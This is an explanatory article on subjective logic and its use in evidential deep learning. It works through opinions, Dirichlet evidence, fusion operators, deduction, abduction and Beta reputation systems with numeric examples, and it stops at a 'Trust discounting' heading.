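# Subjective logic and evidential deep learning: measuring what a classifier does not know

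## How an opinion encodes uncertainty about a probability

Subjective logic is a form of probabilistic logic in which every probability comes with a measure of how little evidence there is for it. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, published a first version in 1997 and has extended it since. Its basic object is the *opinion*, a list of numbers that records belief for a proposition, belief against it, and the share of belief left uncommitted for lack of evidence. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have used opinions in neural networks that sort inputs into classes. They call this approach evidential deep learning, and they train the network to output an opinion instead of only probabilities. Much of the appeal is that it takes less computation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues,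 2024), an evidential network needs a single pass, while the mainstream alternatives generally run a network several times or add parameters to it.

Two people can give the same probability on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who has tossed a fair coin thousands of times puts the chance of heads at 0.5. Someone asked whether there is life on a planet in a particular solar system may also answer 0.5, because they have no reason to lean either way. Both would accept the same bets today, but ten heads in a row should hardly move the first estimate, whereas one good measurement of the planet's atmosphere could move the second almost anywhere. Jøsang motivates the theory with this pair of examples in *Subjective Logic* (2013). In the tutorial *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (2016), he replaces the planet with the proposition that Oswald killed Kennedy.

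Only the result of the next toss remains uncertain for the coin. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data does not remove it. The uncertainty about the planet is *epistemic*. It comes from lack of knowledge, so more data should reduce it. In classification, Gao and colleagues attribute aleatoric uncertainty to noise, wrong labels and classes that resemble each other, such as a handwritten 0 and 6. They expect high epistemic uncertainty for inputs that differ a good deal from the training data.

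The literature on subjective logic has not always used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as machine learning does. In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) describe an observer's uncertainty about whether a die is loaded as "aleatory", and they note that enough throws would reduce it. In machine learning, that uncertainty is epistemic, and only the variation in results from a die of known bias is aleatoric. The machine-learning usage is the relevant one for evidential networks.

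### Distributions over probabilities

A single number cannot show the difference between the coin and the planet, but a probability density can. Let p be the unknown chance of a "yes". The density over the possible values of p, from 0 to 1, has a tall, narrow peak at 0.5 for the coin and is flat for the planet. This density is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probabilities.

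The usual curve for a yes-or-no question is the *Beta distribution*. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α+β), and its density is flat when α = β = 1. The parameters work like counts because, under Bayes' rule, an observed "yes" multiplies the density by p, which raises α by one, and an observed "no" multiplies it by 1−p, which raises β by one. Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* gives the example of an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Before any draw, the curve for "red" is Beta(1, 1). After seven red draws and one black, it is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8.

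The curve's width depends mostly on the sum of the parameters. If m is the mean, the variance is m(1−m)/(α+β+1). The flat curve has a standard deviation of 0.289. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.016.

For a question with K possible answers, the same construction yields the *Dirichlet distribution*, a density over lists of probabilities (p₁, …, p_K) that add up to one. It has one positive parameter αᵢ per answer, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(αᵢ−1). The parameters add up to the *Dirichlet strength*, S, and the mean probability of answer i is αᵢ/S. If every parameter equals one, the density is flat over all possible lists. If every parameter is above one, the density concentrates around a point where every answer has some probability, and it does so more tightly as S grows. If every parameter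 is below one, the density concentrates near the corners, where a single answer has nearly all the probability. The Beta distribution is the case K = 2.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty mass

Ordinary probabilities of mutually exclusive answers must add up to one, so even someone who knows nothing has to divide the full amount among the answers. Dempster in the 1960s, and Shafer after him, relaxed this rule. In their theory, a person distributes *belief mass* and may assign some of it to a set of answers without dividing it among the members. Mass on the set of all answers supports no particular answer, so it expresses ignorance. Subjective logic adopts this idea and adds a prior probability for each answer. The word "opinion" reflects the view, stated in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, that beliefs always have a holder and are therefore subjective.

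A *binomial opinion* concerns one proposition, which is true or false. It consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- b, the belief mass for the proposition;
- d, the disbelief, which is belief mass against it;
- u, the *uncertainty mass*, committed to neither side;
- a, the *base rate*, the probability the proposition has before any evidence.

The masses satisfy b + d + u = 1. Acting on an opinion usually requires a single probability, and the *projected probability*, P = b + a·u, provides one. It divides the uncertainty mass between the two answers in proportion to their base rates. In Jøsang's tutorial example, b is 0.4, d is 0.2, u is 0.4 and a is 0.9, so P = 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. Nearly half of this seemingly fairly confident forecast (0.36) comes from the base rate, and the other 0.40 comes from belief.

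A binomial opinion is a point in an equilateral triangle, and its height above the base is its uncertainty u. The bottom corners represent certainty that the proposition is true or false, the top corner represents complete ignorance, and the base is a scale of probabilities. The base rate is marked on the base and joined to the top corner by a line. A parallel line through the opinion meets the base at the projected probability P. The horizontal distance between the opinion and P grows with u and with the base rate's distance from 1/2.

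Base rates matter most when there is little evidence. Jøsang gives the example of a physician assessing an unknown person who walks into a clinic and may have some infection. There is no evidence yet, so u = 1. A default base rate of one half would give a projected probability of infection of 0.5, which is far too high for nearly every disease, so the physician should use the infection's frequency in the population instead. A low base rate also limits which opinions are possible. Since b + u cannot exceed one, u is at most (1−P)/(1−a). For a disease with a base rate of 1%, a projected probability of 0.9 therefore allows an uncertainty mass of at most about 0.1. This makes it incoherent to hold that a patient is very likely infected when almost nothing is known about them, though the physician can still hold that such a patient is probably healthy.

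A *multinomial opinion* extends this to K answers. Each answer i has its own belief mass bᵢ and base rate aᵢ, but there is only one uncertainty mass u, and the belief masses and u add up to one. The projected probability of answer i is bᵢ + aᵢ·u. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022), in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, draw an opinion over three answers as a point in a tetrahedron. In their example, each answer has a belief mass of 0.2, u is 0.4, and the base rates are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the projected probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The evidence supports all three answers equally, so the first has a higher projected probability only because of its base rate.

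A more general *hyper-opinion* can also put belief on sets of answers. For example, a colour-blind observer can believe that a ball is red or green, and certainly neither black nor white, without any belief in red specifically. Jøsang (2016), in *Decision Making Under Vagueness and Uncertainty*, calls this vagueness and separates it from uncertainty mass, because the observer has evidence, but not evidence that can distinguish red from green.

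### From evidence to an opinion and back

Masses and curves turn out to be two notations for the same thing. The link between them is *evidence*, a non-negative number eᵢ for each answer, which one reads as a count of observations in its favour (it need not be a whole number). One more quantity is necessary, the *prior weight* W, which fixes how many observations the base rates are worth. The mapping is then:

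αᵢ = eᵢ + W·aᵢ

bᵢ = eᵢ / (W + total evidence)

u = W / (W + total evidence)

The denominator is just the Dirichlet strength S, so that u = W/S. Suppose someone has made ten observations, eight for a proposition and two against, and sets W = 2 and a = 0.5. The denominator is 12. Belief is 8/12 = 0.667, disbelief is 2/12 = 0.167, and the uncertainty mass is 2/12 = 0.167. The projected probability is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75. On the other side of the mapping stands Beta(9, 3), whose mean is 9/12, again 0.75. Some other cases with the same W and base rate show what moves which number:

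| Evidence for / against | b | d | u | P | Standard deviation of the Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.289 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.120 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 | 0.040 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The top row represents the planet and the bottom row a well-tested coin. They have the same P but very different u. Five against five gives the same u as eight against two, because u depends on the amount of evidence and not on whether the evidence conflicts. Researchers therefore also call u *vacuity* and use a separate term, *dissonance*, for conflict between well-supported answers.

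The Beta curve also lets us calculate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For the row 8 / 2, the next outcome, coded as 1 or 0, has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Of this, 0.0144 is the variance of p itself, which further observations would shrink. The remaining 0.173 is the average of p(1−p), the variance that would remain even if p were known. An opinion can therefore have little epistemic uncertainty even when the outcome is hard to predict.

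Jøsang bases these formulas on three requirements: the projected probability of the opinion must equal the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, belief in an answer must rise with the evidence for it, and u must fall as evidence accumulates. The first requirement means that bᵢ + aᵢ·u = eᵢ/S + aᵢ·W/S, and the mapping matches the two sides term by term, so bᵢ = eᵢ/S and u = W/S. No other mapping satisfies this equation for all base rates if b and u depend only on the evidence and W. Critics have disputed the mapping, but it is exact as arithmetic for a single opinion. An analyst can use it to turn counts into opinions, fuse them with opinions from elsewhere, and convert the result back into a distribution.

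Once W and the base rates are fixed, the mapping is also one-to-one for opinions with u above zero. The opinion determines the evidence, eᵢ = W·bᵢ/u, and adding W·aᵢ to each eᵢ gives the Dirichlet parameters. Subtracting W·aᵢ from each parameter recovers the evidence. This works for every Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are at least W·aᵢ, since a lower parameter would need negative evidence.

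The proviso about W and the base rates matters because the same Beta distribution can represent different opinions, and u can't be calculated from it without knowing how much of the distribution to count as prior. Jøsang points out in *Belief Calculus* that a binomial opinion has three numbers that can vary freely and a Beta distribution only two, so he adds the base rate to the Beta distribution as a third. With W = 2, Beta(9, 3) represents eight observations in favour and two against if the base rate is 0.5, but 7.2 in favour and 2.8 against if it is 0.9. With W = 6 and a base rate of 0.5, the same distribution represents six observations in favour and none against, and the uncertainty mass is 0.5 instead of 0.167.

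An opinion with u = 0 requires infinite evidence, because eᵢ = W·bᵢ/u has no finite value for any answer with nonzero belief. Its density collapses to a single point and the base rates no longer matter, leaving an ordinary probability. Jøsang calls such an opinion *dogmatic*. No finite number of tosses can make an opinion about a coin dogmatic, and even a thousand leave u at 0.002. Jøsang does not conclude that everyone who states a plain probability is being dogmatic, because ordinary notation gives them no way to record their uncertainty. An opinion with u = 1 is *vacuous*, which means it has no evidence and projects to the base rates.

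### How much the prior weight matters

For yes-or-no questions, W is usually set to 2. With equal base rates, the vacuous opinion then corresponds to the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of p as equally plausible. With K > 2 possible answers, a flat distribution requires W = K, so evidential networks usually set W to the number of classes.

The choice of prior weight W has a large effect on both the uncertainty mass u and the projected probabilities. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence in total, u is 10/50 = 0.20 if W = 10 and 2/42 = 0.048 if W = 2. If all the evidence favours one class and the base rates are equal, the projected probability of that class is 0.82 with W = 10 and 0.957 with W = 2. An uncertainty mass of 0.2 therefore means little unless W is known, and it is a mistake to compare values of u between systems with different prior weights.

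Jøsang has long argued against letting W grow with the number of answers. In his example, there are 100 possible events, and one of them has occurred in all of 100 observations. The projected probability of that event is only about one half with W = 100, compared with 0.98 with W = 2. He finds the result for W = 100 counterintuitive, and it is hard to disagree if the observations are the only evidence.

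His urn with balls of three markings provides another reason to keep W fixed. Eight draws have produced six balls of the first marking and one of each other. With W = 2 and equal base rates, the projected probability of the first marking is 2/3. Merging the other two markings into a single answer, "not the first", with a base rate of 2/3, leaves it at 2/3. If W instead equalled the number of answers, the probability would be 7/11 (0.636) before the merger and 0.667 after it. It is awkward for an estimate to change when the alternatives are merely regrouped, particularly for classifiers, whose classes are often chosen for convenience.

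But a fixed W = 2 also has a drawback. With three answers and no evidence, every Dirichlet parameter is 2/3, so the density is concentrated near the corners. This is an odd way to represent ignorance, because it looks like an expectation that a single answer will dominate.

Jøsang and colleagues try to satisfy both demands with a weight that shrinks as evidence comes in:

W = (K + 2K × total evidence) / (1 + K × total evidence)

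Without evidence, W equals K, so the vacuous opinion is flat. As evidence accumulates, W quickly approaches 2. With three classes, each observed once, W is already 2.1, and with ten classes, a single observation lowers it from 10 to about 2.7. They reject Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, which sets W to K/2, because it is not flat and its weight still grows with the number of classes.

Their formula does what they intended, but it doesn't keep the prior fixed. In ordinary Bayesian updating, an observation adds to one parameter and leaves the others unchanged. Here, the first observation among ten classes raises one parameter from 1 to about 1.27 and cuts the other nine from 1 to about 0.27. The prior is therefore no longer a fixed statement of what someone thought before seeing the data, and a Bayesian might ask how to interpret it. The difficulty of choosing the strength of a Dirichlet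 prior predates subjective logic and also arises outside it. De Campos and Benavoli's *Inference with Multinomial Data* treats the choice as an estimation problem, judges the options by mean-squared error, and also favors a weaker prior.

### Softmax, and how researchers test an uncertainty score

Most neural classifiers end with the *softmax* function, which takes one raw score zᵢ per class and returns exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but they give only one set of class probabilities, whereas an opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Three scores of 0 and three scores of 100 both turn into one third each. If the same numbers were evidence, with W = 3 and equal base rates, the projected probabilities would still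 be one third each, but u would be 1 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. An evidential network is meant to keep this information. Whether training can teach a network to produce sensible evidence is a separate and much harder question.

Researchers mostly test uncertainty scores on two practical tasks. In *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, the score should distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. For instance, a network trained on handwritten digits should assign a high u to a photograph of a shoe. In *selective classification*, the system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. It does well if it is more accurate on the inputs it answers than it would be if it had to answer all of them.

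The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In OOD detection, the positive cases are the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs have a u of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two familiar ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The unfamiliar input has the higher u in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC can also measure error detection, with the network's wrong answers as the positive cases.

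The AUROC depends only on the order of the u values, not their size. If the number of classes and the evidence stay fixed, changing W from 10 to 2 lowers every u between 0 and 1 but preserves the ranking. The AUROC therefore stays the same, although a threshold for abstaining would have to change.

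## Combining opinions and reasoning from them

Subjective logic also has rules, or *operators*, for combining opinions. Some merge several sources' opinions about the same proposition, and others derive an opinion about one proposition from opinions about others. Jøsang wants the conclusions to reflect any ignorance about the inputs. An analyst who knows nothing about one input can enter a vacuous opinion instead of making up a probability, and the uncertainty mass of the conclusion should then show how much the missing information mattered.

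Jøsang also wants each operator to agree with probability theory when every input has u = 0, and with a truth table when every input is certainly true or certainly false. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* therefore presents subjective logic as an extension of both probability theory and binary logic.

An opinion in subjective logic has a probability even when there is no evidence, unlike the truth value "undefined" in Kleene's three-valued logic. In Kleene's logic, joining undefined propositions with AND always gives "undefined", no matter how many there are. Jøsang objects that someone can have no idea whether the first toss of a coin will be heads and still be nearly sure that a long run of tosses won't be all heads. In subjective logic, joining ten independent vacuous opinions with base rates of 1/2 gives another vacuous opinion, but its projected probability is only about 0.001.

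### Adding or averaging evidence

How to merge two opinions depends on whether their evidence is independent. Jøsang gives the example of two sensors that observe the same process. If they observe it at different times, their observations are independent, and *cumulative fusion* adds their evidence together. If they observe it during the same period, adding would count the same events twice, so *averaging fusion* takes the mean of their evidence.

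Suppose source A has eight observations for a proposition and two against, which gives the earlier opinion of (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Source B has one observation for and four against, which gives (0.143, 0.571, 0.286) with the same W = 2. Cumulative fusion produces nine observations for and six against, or (0.529, 0.353, 0.118). Averaging fusion produces 4.5 for and 3 against, or (0.474, 0.316, 0.211).

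The same results follow directly from the masses. For cumulative fusion:

b = (bᴬ·uᴮ + bᴮ·uᴬ) / (uᴬ + uᴮ − uᴬ·uᴮ)

u = uᴬ·uᴮ / (uᴬ + uᴮ − uᴬ·uᴮ)

For averaging fusion:

b = (bᴬ·uᴮ + bᴮ·uᴬ) / (uᴬ + uᴮ)

u = 2·uᴬ·uᴮ / (uᴬ + uᴮ)

The formula for disbelief, or for belief in any further answer, has the same form as the one for b. Each source's belief is multiplied by the other's uncertainty, so the better-informed source has more influence. W cancels out of the formulas as long as both sources use the same value. Cumulative fusion is ordinary Bayesian updating with the prior counted once. A corresponds to Beta(9, 3) and B to Beta(2, 5), and the fused opinion corresponds to Beta(10, 7). Adding the parameters of A and B would give Beta(11, 8), which counts the prior twice.

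Choosing the wrong operator can distort the uncertainty u. If B merely repeats what A reported, cumulative fusion counts the same evidence twice and lowers u from 0.167 to 0.091, while averaging fusion returns A's opinion unchanged. If B has no evidence, cumulative fusion leaves A's opinion unchanged, but averaging halves A's evidence and raises u to 0.286. Averaging also depends on the order in which opinions are combined. If an analyst averages A with B and then averages the result with C, C gets half the weight. Many real sources overlap only in part. Jøsang refers to a hybrid operator for these cases, but the analyst still has to know how large the overlap is.

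Combining two dogmatic opinions requires special treatment because both have u = 0, which makes the formulas 0/0. In this case, Jøsang takes a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. The opinions don't determine the weights, so these have to come from elsewhere.

Fusion is reversible if one of the original opinions is still available. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, defines operators that remove one source's contribution from a fused opinion. For cumulative fusion, subtracting B's observations (one and four) from the fused totals (nine and six) leaves A's observations (eight and two).

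### Dempster's rule and belief constraint fusion

Dempster's rule is the original method for combining belief masses, and subjective logic keeps it under the name *belief constraint fusion*. It multiplies every mass of one source by every mass of the other. For A and B, this gives nine products:

| | B for (0.143) | B against (0.571) | B uncommitted (0.286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A for (0.667)** | 0.095, for | 0.381, conflict | 0.190, for |
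| **A against (0.167)** | 0.024, conflict | 0.095, against | 0.048, against |
| **A uncommitted (0.167)** | 0.024, for | 0.095, against | 0.048, uncommitted |

Where one source is uncommitted, the product goes to whatever the other supports. Where they contradict each other, the rule discards the product, and it divides the remaining ones by their total so that they again add up to one. In symbols:

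Con = bᴬ·dᴮ + dᴬ·bᴮ

b = (bᴬ·uᴮ + bᴮ·uᴬ + bᴬ·bᴮ) / (1 − Con)

u = uᴬ·uᴮ / (1 − Con)

The conflict Con is 0.405 here, and the result is (0.52, 0.40, 0.08). For hyper-opinions, the product of two masses goes to the set of answers their sets share, or to the conflict if they share none.

| Opinion | b | d | u | P | Equivalent evidence, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 8 / 2 |
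| B | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 1 / 4 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.118 | 0.588 | 9 / 6 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.474 | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.579 | 4.5 / 3 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 13 / 10 |

Dempster's rule gives the lowest uncertainty even though A and B disagree. Its u of 0.08 corresponds to 23 observations, but the sources made only 15 between them. Cumulative fusion uses only the five cells of the first table where at least one source is uncommitted. Dempster's rule also uses the two cells where both sources commit to the same answer, and each of these adds the equivalent of four observations that neither source made. Cumulative fusion is therefore the right choice for sources that have counted outcomes of the same process.

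Jøsang thinks Dempster's rule suits a different problem, finding the choice that satisfies several people's constraints. In his example, Alice puts 0.99 of her preference on one film and 0.01 on a second, while Bob puts 0.99 on a third film and 0.01 on the second. The rule puts all the mass on the second film, which is sensible because it is the only one that both will accept. Lotfi Zadeh had used the same numbers, for two doctors and three diagnoses, to object to the rule. In that case, the rule assigns certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors nearly ruled out. Jøsang agrees that this is unacceptable and says that the doctors' case typically calls for averaging, which with equal weights gives the three diagnoses 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495.

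The film example also shows how sharply the rule can react to small changes. If Alice and Bob each move 0.01 from their favourite film to uncertainty, the mass on the shared film drops from 1 to 0.015, and each favourite gets 0.49. Jøsang considers this reasonable too, since each friend now finds the other's favourite acceptable. But people stating their preferences can hardly be expected to tell an uncertainty of 0 from one of 0.01. If the two preferences conflict completely, 1 − Con is zero and the rule gives no result. Jøsang takes this to mean that the friends don't go to the cinema together.

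### AND, and why its result is approximate

Fusion concerns one proposition, whereas *multiplication* gives an opinion about "x and y" from opinions about two independent propositions. The formulas are:

b = bₓ·bᵧ + [(1−aₓ)·aᵧ·bₓ·uᵧ + aₓ·(1−aᵧ)·uₓ·bᵧ] / (1 − aₓ·aᵧ)

d = dₓ + dᵧ − dₓ·dᵧ

u = uₓ·uᵧ + [(1−aᵧ)·bₓ·uᵧ + (1−aₓ)·uₓ·bᵧ] / (1 − aₓ·aᵧ)

a = aₓ·aᵧ

The multiplication formulas are mainly meant to make the projected probability of the result equal the product of the two projected probabilities. Suppose two sensors examine an egg. One outputs the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that it is male, with a base rate of 0.5, and the other outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) that it has a certain mutation, with a base rate of 0.2. The projected probabilities are 0.85 and 0.74. For "male with the mutation", the formulas give b = 0.609, d = 0.190, u = 0.201 and a base rate of 0.1, so P = 0.609 + 0.1 × 0.201 = 0.629,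 which equals 0.85 × 0.74.

The uncertainty mass u depends on how the opinions are multiplied. Jøsang also multiplies the same two opinions using a version that covers all four combinations of sex and mutation at once. The projected probability of "male with the mutation" is again 0.629, but u is 0.02 under one method of distributing the masses and 0.09 under the other. He recommends the second method because it preserves more uncertainty. Its u is still less than half of the 0.201 above, because all four combinations now share one uncertainty mass. "Female without the mutation" has a projected probability of only 0.039 and a base rate of 0.4, so a u above about 0.1 would make its belief mass negative.

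Multiplication is an approximation because the product of two Beta-distributed probabilities generally doesn't have a Beta distribution. In the simplest case, Q and R are independent probabilities with vacuous opinions and base rates of 1/2, so each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability that Q·R is at most p is p − p·ln p, and its derivative, −ln p, is the exact density of the product. No Beta density has this shape. The operator returns a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 1/4, which corresponds to Beta(1/2, 3/2). Both distributions have a mean of 1/4, but the exact standard deviation is 0.22 and the approximate one is 0.25.

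According to Jøsang, the error grows with the uncertainty of the inputs, so this is the worst case. He accepts the error because exact products generally involve hypergeometric functions, which soon become unmanageable in larger models. Critics dispute how accurate the operators are.

In subjective logic, "and" also does not distribute over "or". The opinion on "x and (y or z)" can differ from the opinion on "(x and y) or (x and z)", because "x and y" and "x and z" share x and so are generally not independent. The analyst has to write formulas so that the propositions being combined are independent.

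### Deduction

Jøsang's *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic* extends conditional inference from logic and probability to opinions. Deduction starts from an opinion about x, an opinion about y if x is true, and another about y if x is false. The corresponding formula in ordinary probability is P(y) = P(x)·P(y|x) + P(not x)·P(y|not x).

Let x be "it will snow tonight" and y "the first train will be late". Jøsang's book has a worked example whose numbers fit this story. If it snows, the opinion about a late train is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), and if it doesn't, it is (0.40, 0.52, 0.08). The opinion about snow is (0, 0.38, 0.62), so there is some evidence against snow, none for it, and a great deal of ignorance. All base rates are 0.5. The calculation then has four steps:

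1. Find the projected probability of y. Snow projects to 0.31, and the two conditional opinions project to 0.94 and 0.44. This gives 0.31 × 0.94 + 0.69 × 0.44 = 0.595.
2. Find the opinion about y that would follow if nothing at all were known about x. Its projected probability must be 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.69. Its uncertainty mass is as large as possible, but belief and disbelief may not fall below the smaller of their values in the two conditional opinions, here 0.40 and 0.02. The result is (0.40, 0.02, 0.58).
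3. Average the three uncertainty masses, weighted by the belief, disbelief and uncertainty about x: 0 × 0.08 + 0.38 × 0.08 + 0.62 × 0.58 = 0.39.
4. Choose belief and disbelief to match the projected probability from the first step. Belief is 0.595 − 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.40, and disbelief is the remaining 0.21.

The opinion that the train will be late is therefore (0.40, 0.21, 0.39). If a reliable forecast had put the chance of snow at exactly 0.31, the projected probability would still be 0.595, but the uncertainty u would be only 0.08. Ignorance about the weather thus carries over into the conclusion, as Jøsang intended, but only if the weather matters. If the two conditional opinions were identical, the conclusion would equal them regardless of what was known about snow.

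The second step allows this much uncertainty only when one conditional opinion has the higher belief and the other has the higher disbelief, as in this case. The two conditional opinions and the opinion from the second step are the corners of a smaller triangle inside the opinion triangle for y. Deduction maps the opinion about x to the corresponding point in the smaller triangle.

### Abduction and base rates

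Often the conditional opinions run the wrong way. A laboratory knows how often a test is positive among infected and uninfected people, but a physician wants to know whether a patient with a positive test is infected. *Abduction* first inverts the conditionals and then applies deduction. The inversion uses Bayes' theorem, with the base rate of infection as the prior:

P(infected | positive) = a·P(positive | infected) / [a·P(positive | infected) + (1−a)·P(positive | not infected)]

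If a medical test detects 90% of infections, gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people, and the base rate of infection is 1%, the probability that someone who tests positive is infected is 0.154. With a default base rate of one half, it would be 0.947. Jøsang also uses medical testing as an example in his tutorial, and calls the inversion of conditional opinions the subjective Bayes' theorem.

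Bayes' theorem gives only the projected probability, so the method also needs a rule for how much uncertainty the inverted opinion should have. For questions with several answers, Jøsang's book sets the uncertainty as high as the projected probabilities and base rates allow. He reasons that a base rate counts as a vacuous opinion, and that combining anything with a vacuous opinion should give a very uncertain result.

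He applies this to a problem in military intelligence. Country B's analysts consider three plans that country A may have, with base rates of 0.7 for no aggression, 0.2 for minor operations and 0.1 for an invasion. They also have probabilities for troop movements under each plan:

| Plan | No movement | Minor movement | Full mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggression | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minor operations | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
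| Invasion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Spies report that some movement has certainly occurred, and that minor movement and full mobilisation are equally likely. Ordinary probability gives 0.54 for no aggression, 0.31 for minor operations and 0.15 for an invasion. Abduction with opinions gives the same projected probabilities, but the belief masses are 0, 0.16 and 0.07, and the uncertainty u is 0.77. Jøsang concludes that the probabilities alone are misleading. Peace seems the most likely outcome only because of its high base rate, and all the firm evidence supports one of the two kinds of aggression.

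That warning is useful, but a Bayesian could give it without opinions, by pointing out that the reports lowered the probability of peace from 0.70 to 0.54. The high value of u, 0.77, is also odd, because every opinion that went into the calculation had u = 0. It comes entirely from the rule for inverting conditionals, and would be just as high if the base rate of 0.7 rested on centuries of records. The calculus is supposed to agree with probability theory when u = 0, but here only the projected probabilities do.

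Jøsang's book also gives a different rule for propositions that are simply true or false, which multiplies the maximum uncertainty by a factor that is small when the conditional opinions are certain and discriminate well. For the positive test above, this rule gives u = 0.13, whereas the rule for several answers would give 0.85. The projected probability is 0.154 in both cases. An uncertainty mass obtained by abduction thus depends heavily on a choice of convention and is hard to interpret as a measure of missing evidence alone.

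### Subjective networks

Larger problems involve many propositions that depend on one another. A *Bayesian network* represents each variable as a node, with arrows from the variables that influence it and a table of conditional probabilities. Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Networks*, object that the standard algorithms need an exact value for every probability in these tables, even where nobody can supply one reliably. They replace the conditional probabilities with conditional opinions.

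Their example is a network for type 2 diabetes, with arrows from the disease to obesity, old age, family history and past episodes of high blood glucose. Far fewer people have diabetes than don't, so the conditional opinions for diabetics rest on smaller samples and should have a higher u. The opinions on family history and past glucose depend on memory or old records, so they should also have a higher u than those on age and obesity. As with the unknown patient in the clinic, the opinion on diabetes itself can start out vacuous, with the prevalence as its base rate. An ordinary Bayesian network could use the same estimates but wouldn't record which are weak.

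Inference in such a network is harder. In a simple chain from X to Y to Z, one can apply deduction twice, but Ivanovska and colleagues concede that inference in most of these networks "remains a challenge". An ordinary Bayesian network multiplies its conditional probabilities into a joint distribution over all the variables, and obtains any conditional probability by dividing one joint probability by another. Subjective logic has no general equivalent of either operation. The analyst can replace every opinion with its projected probabilities and solve the resulting Bayesian network as usual, but this does not determine how uncertain the answer should be, which was the reason for using opinions.

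One proposed alternative computes a separate opinion along each path that leads to a node and then fuses them. This again raises the question of whether the paths carry independent evidence. Jøsang's tutorial adds a second network of the people or instruments that supply the opinions. Its links record how much one source trusts another, so an analyst can discount doubtful opinions before using them in the calculation.

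## Trust between agents and chains of testimony

The fusion rules treat each source's evidence as reliable. This doesn't work in online markets, where buyers deal with strangers and some reviewers are careless or dishonest. Researchers have therefore also used opinions to represent trust. The proposition is then that a person or device is reliable, and the evidence is its past behaviour.

### The Beta reputation system

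*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) treats customer ratings as observations. A seller with r good and s bad ratings has the distribution Beta(r+1, s+1), and the seller's score is its mean, (r+1)/(r+s+2). A new seller starts at 0.5, and one with eight good ratings and two bad ones scores 0.75. A buyer who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to each count. The site can also give large purchases more weight, so that sellers can't build a reputation on small ones.

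The score assumes that sellers don't change. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) call the Beta model static because it gives each party one fixed probability of behaving well. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to multiply both counts by a *forgetting factor* f, between 0 and 1, before adding each new rating. Suppose a seller receives ten good ratings and then five bad ones. Without forgetting, the score is still 11/17, or 0.65. With f = 0.8, the counts shrink to 1.46 good and 3.36 bad, and the score is 0.36. But forgetting also limits how much anyone can learn about a steady seller. With f = 0.8, the counts never add up to more than 5, so even a seller with a flawless record can't score above 6/7, and the uncertainty mass u can't fall below 2/7.

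The system also gives less weight to ratings from people with a poor reputation. If the rater has R good and S bad ratings of their own, the r good ratings they give count as

2·R·r / [(S+2)·(r+s+2) + 2·R]

A single good rating then counts as 0.997 if the rater has 1,000 good ratings and no bad ones, as 0.625 if they have five good ones and no bad ones, and as 0.29 if they have three of each. A newcomer's rating counts as 0. If every member started as a newcomer, no rating could ever count, so the site has to vouch for some members at the start.

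This weighting assumes that people who trade honestly also rate honestly. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good reputations by making honest sales and praising each other. Honest sales would raise their standing in the Beta system too, and their praise for each other would then count.

Unfair ratings can also damage an honest seller. Suppose ten buyers have each rated a seller once, eight of them favourably, and a rival then posts ten bad ratings from one account. The score drops from 0.75 to 0.41. Whitby and colleagues later extended the system with a filter that removes ratings out of line with the majority. Filters of this kind need a clear majority of fair ratings. One such filter computes a Beta curve from each rater's own ratings and removes the rater if the seller's combined score falls in the outermost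 1% of the curve on either side. The rival's curve is Beta(1, 11), which has 99% of its area below 0.34, so the filter removes the rival and the score returns to 0.75. But if the rival spreads the ten ratings over ten accounts, each account's curve is Beta(1, 2), which is too wide to rule out 0.41, so all ten ratings stay.

### Trust discounting

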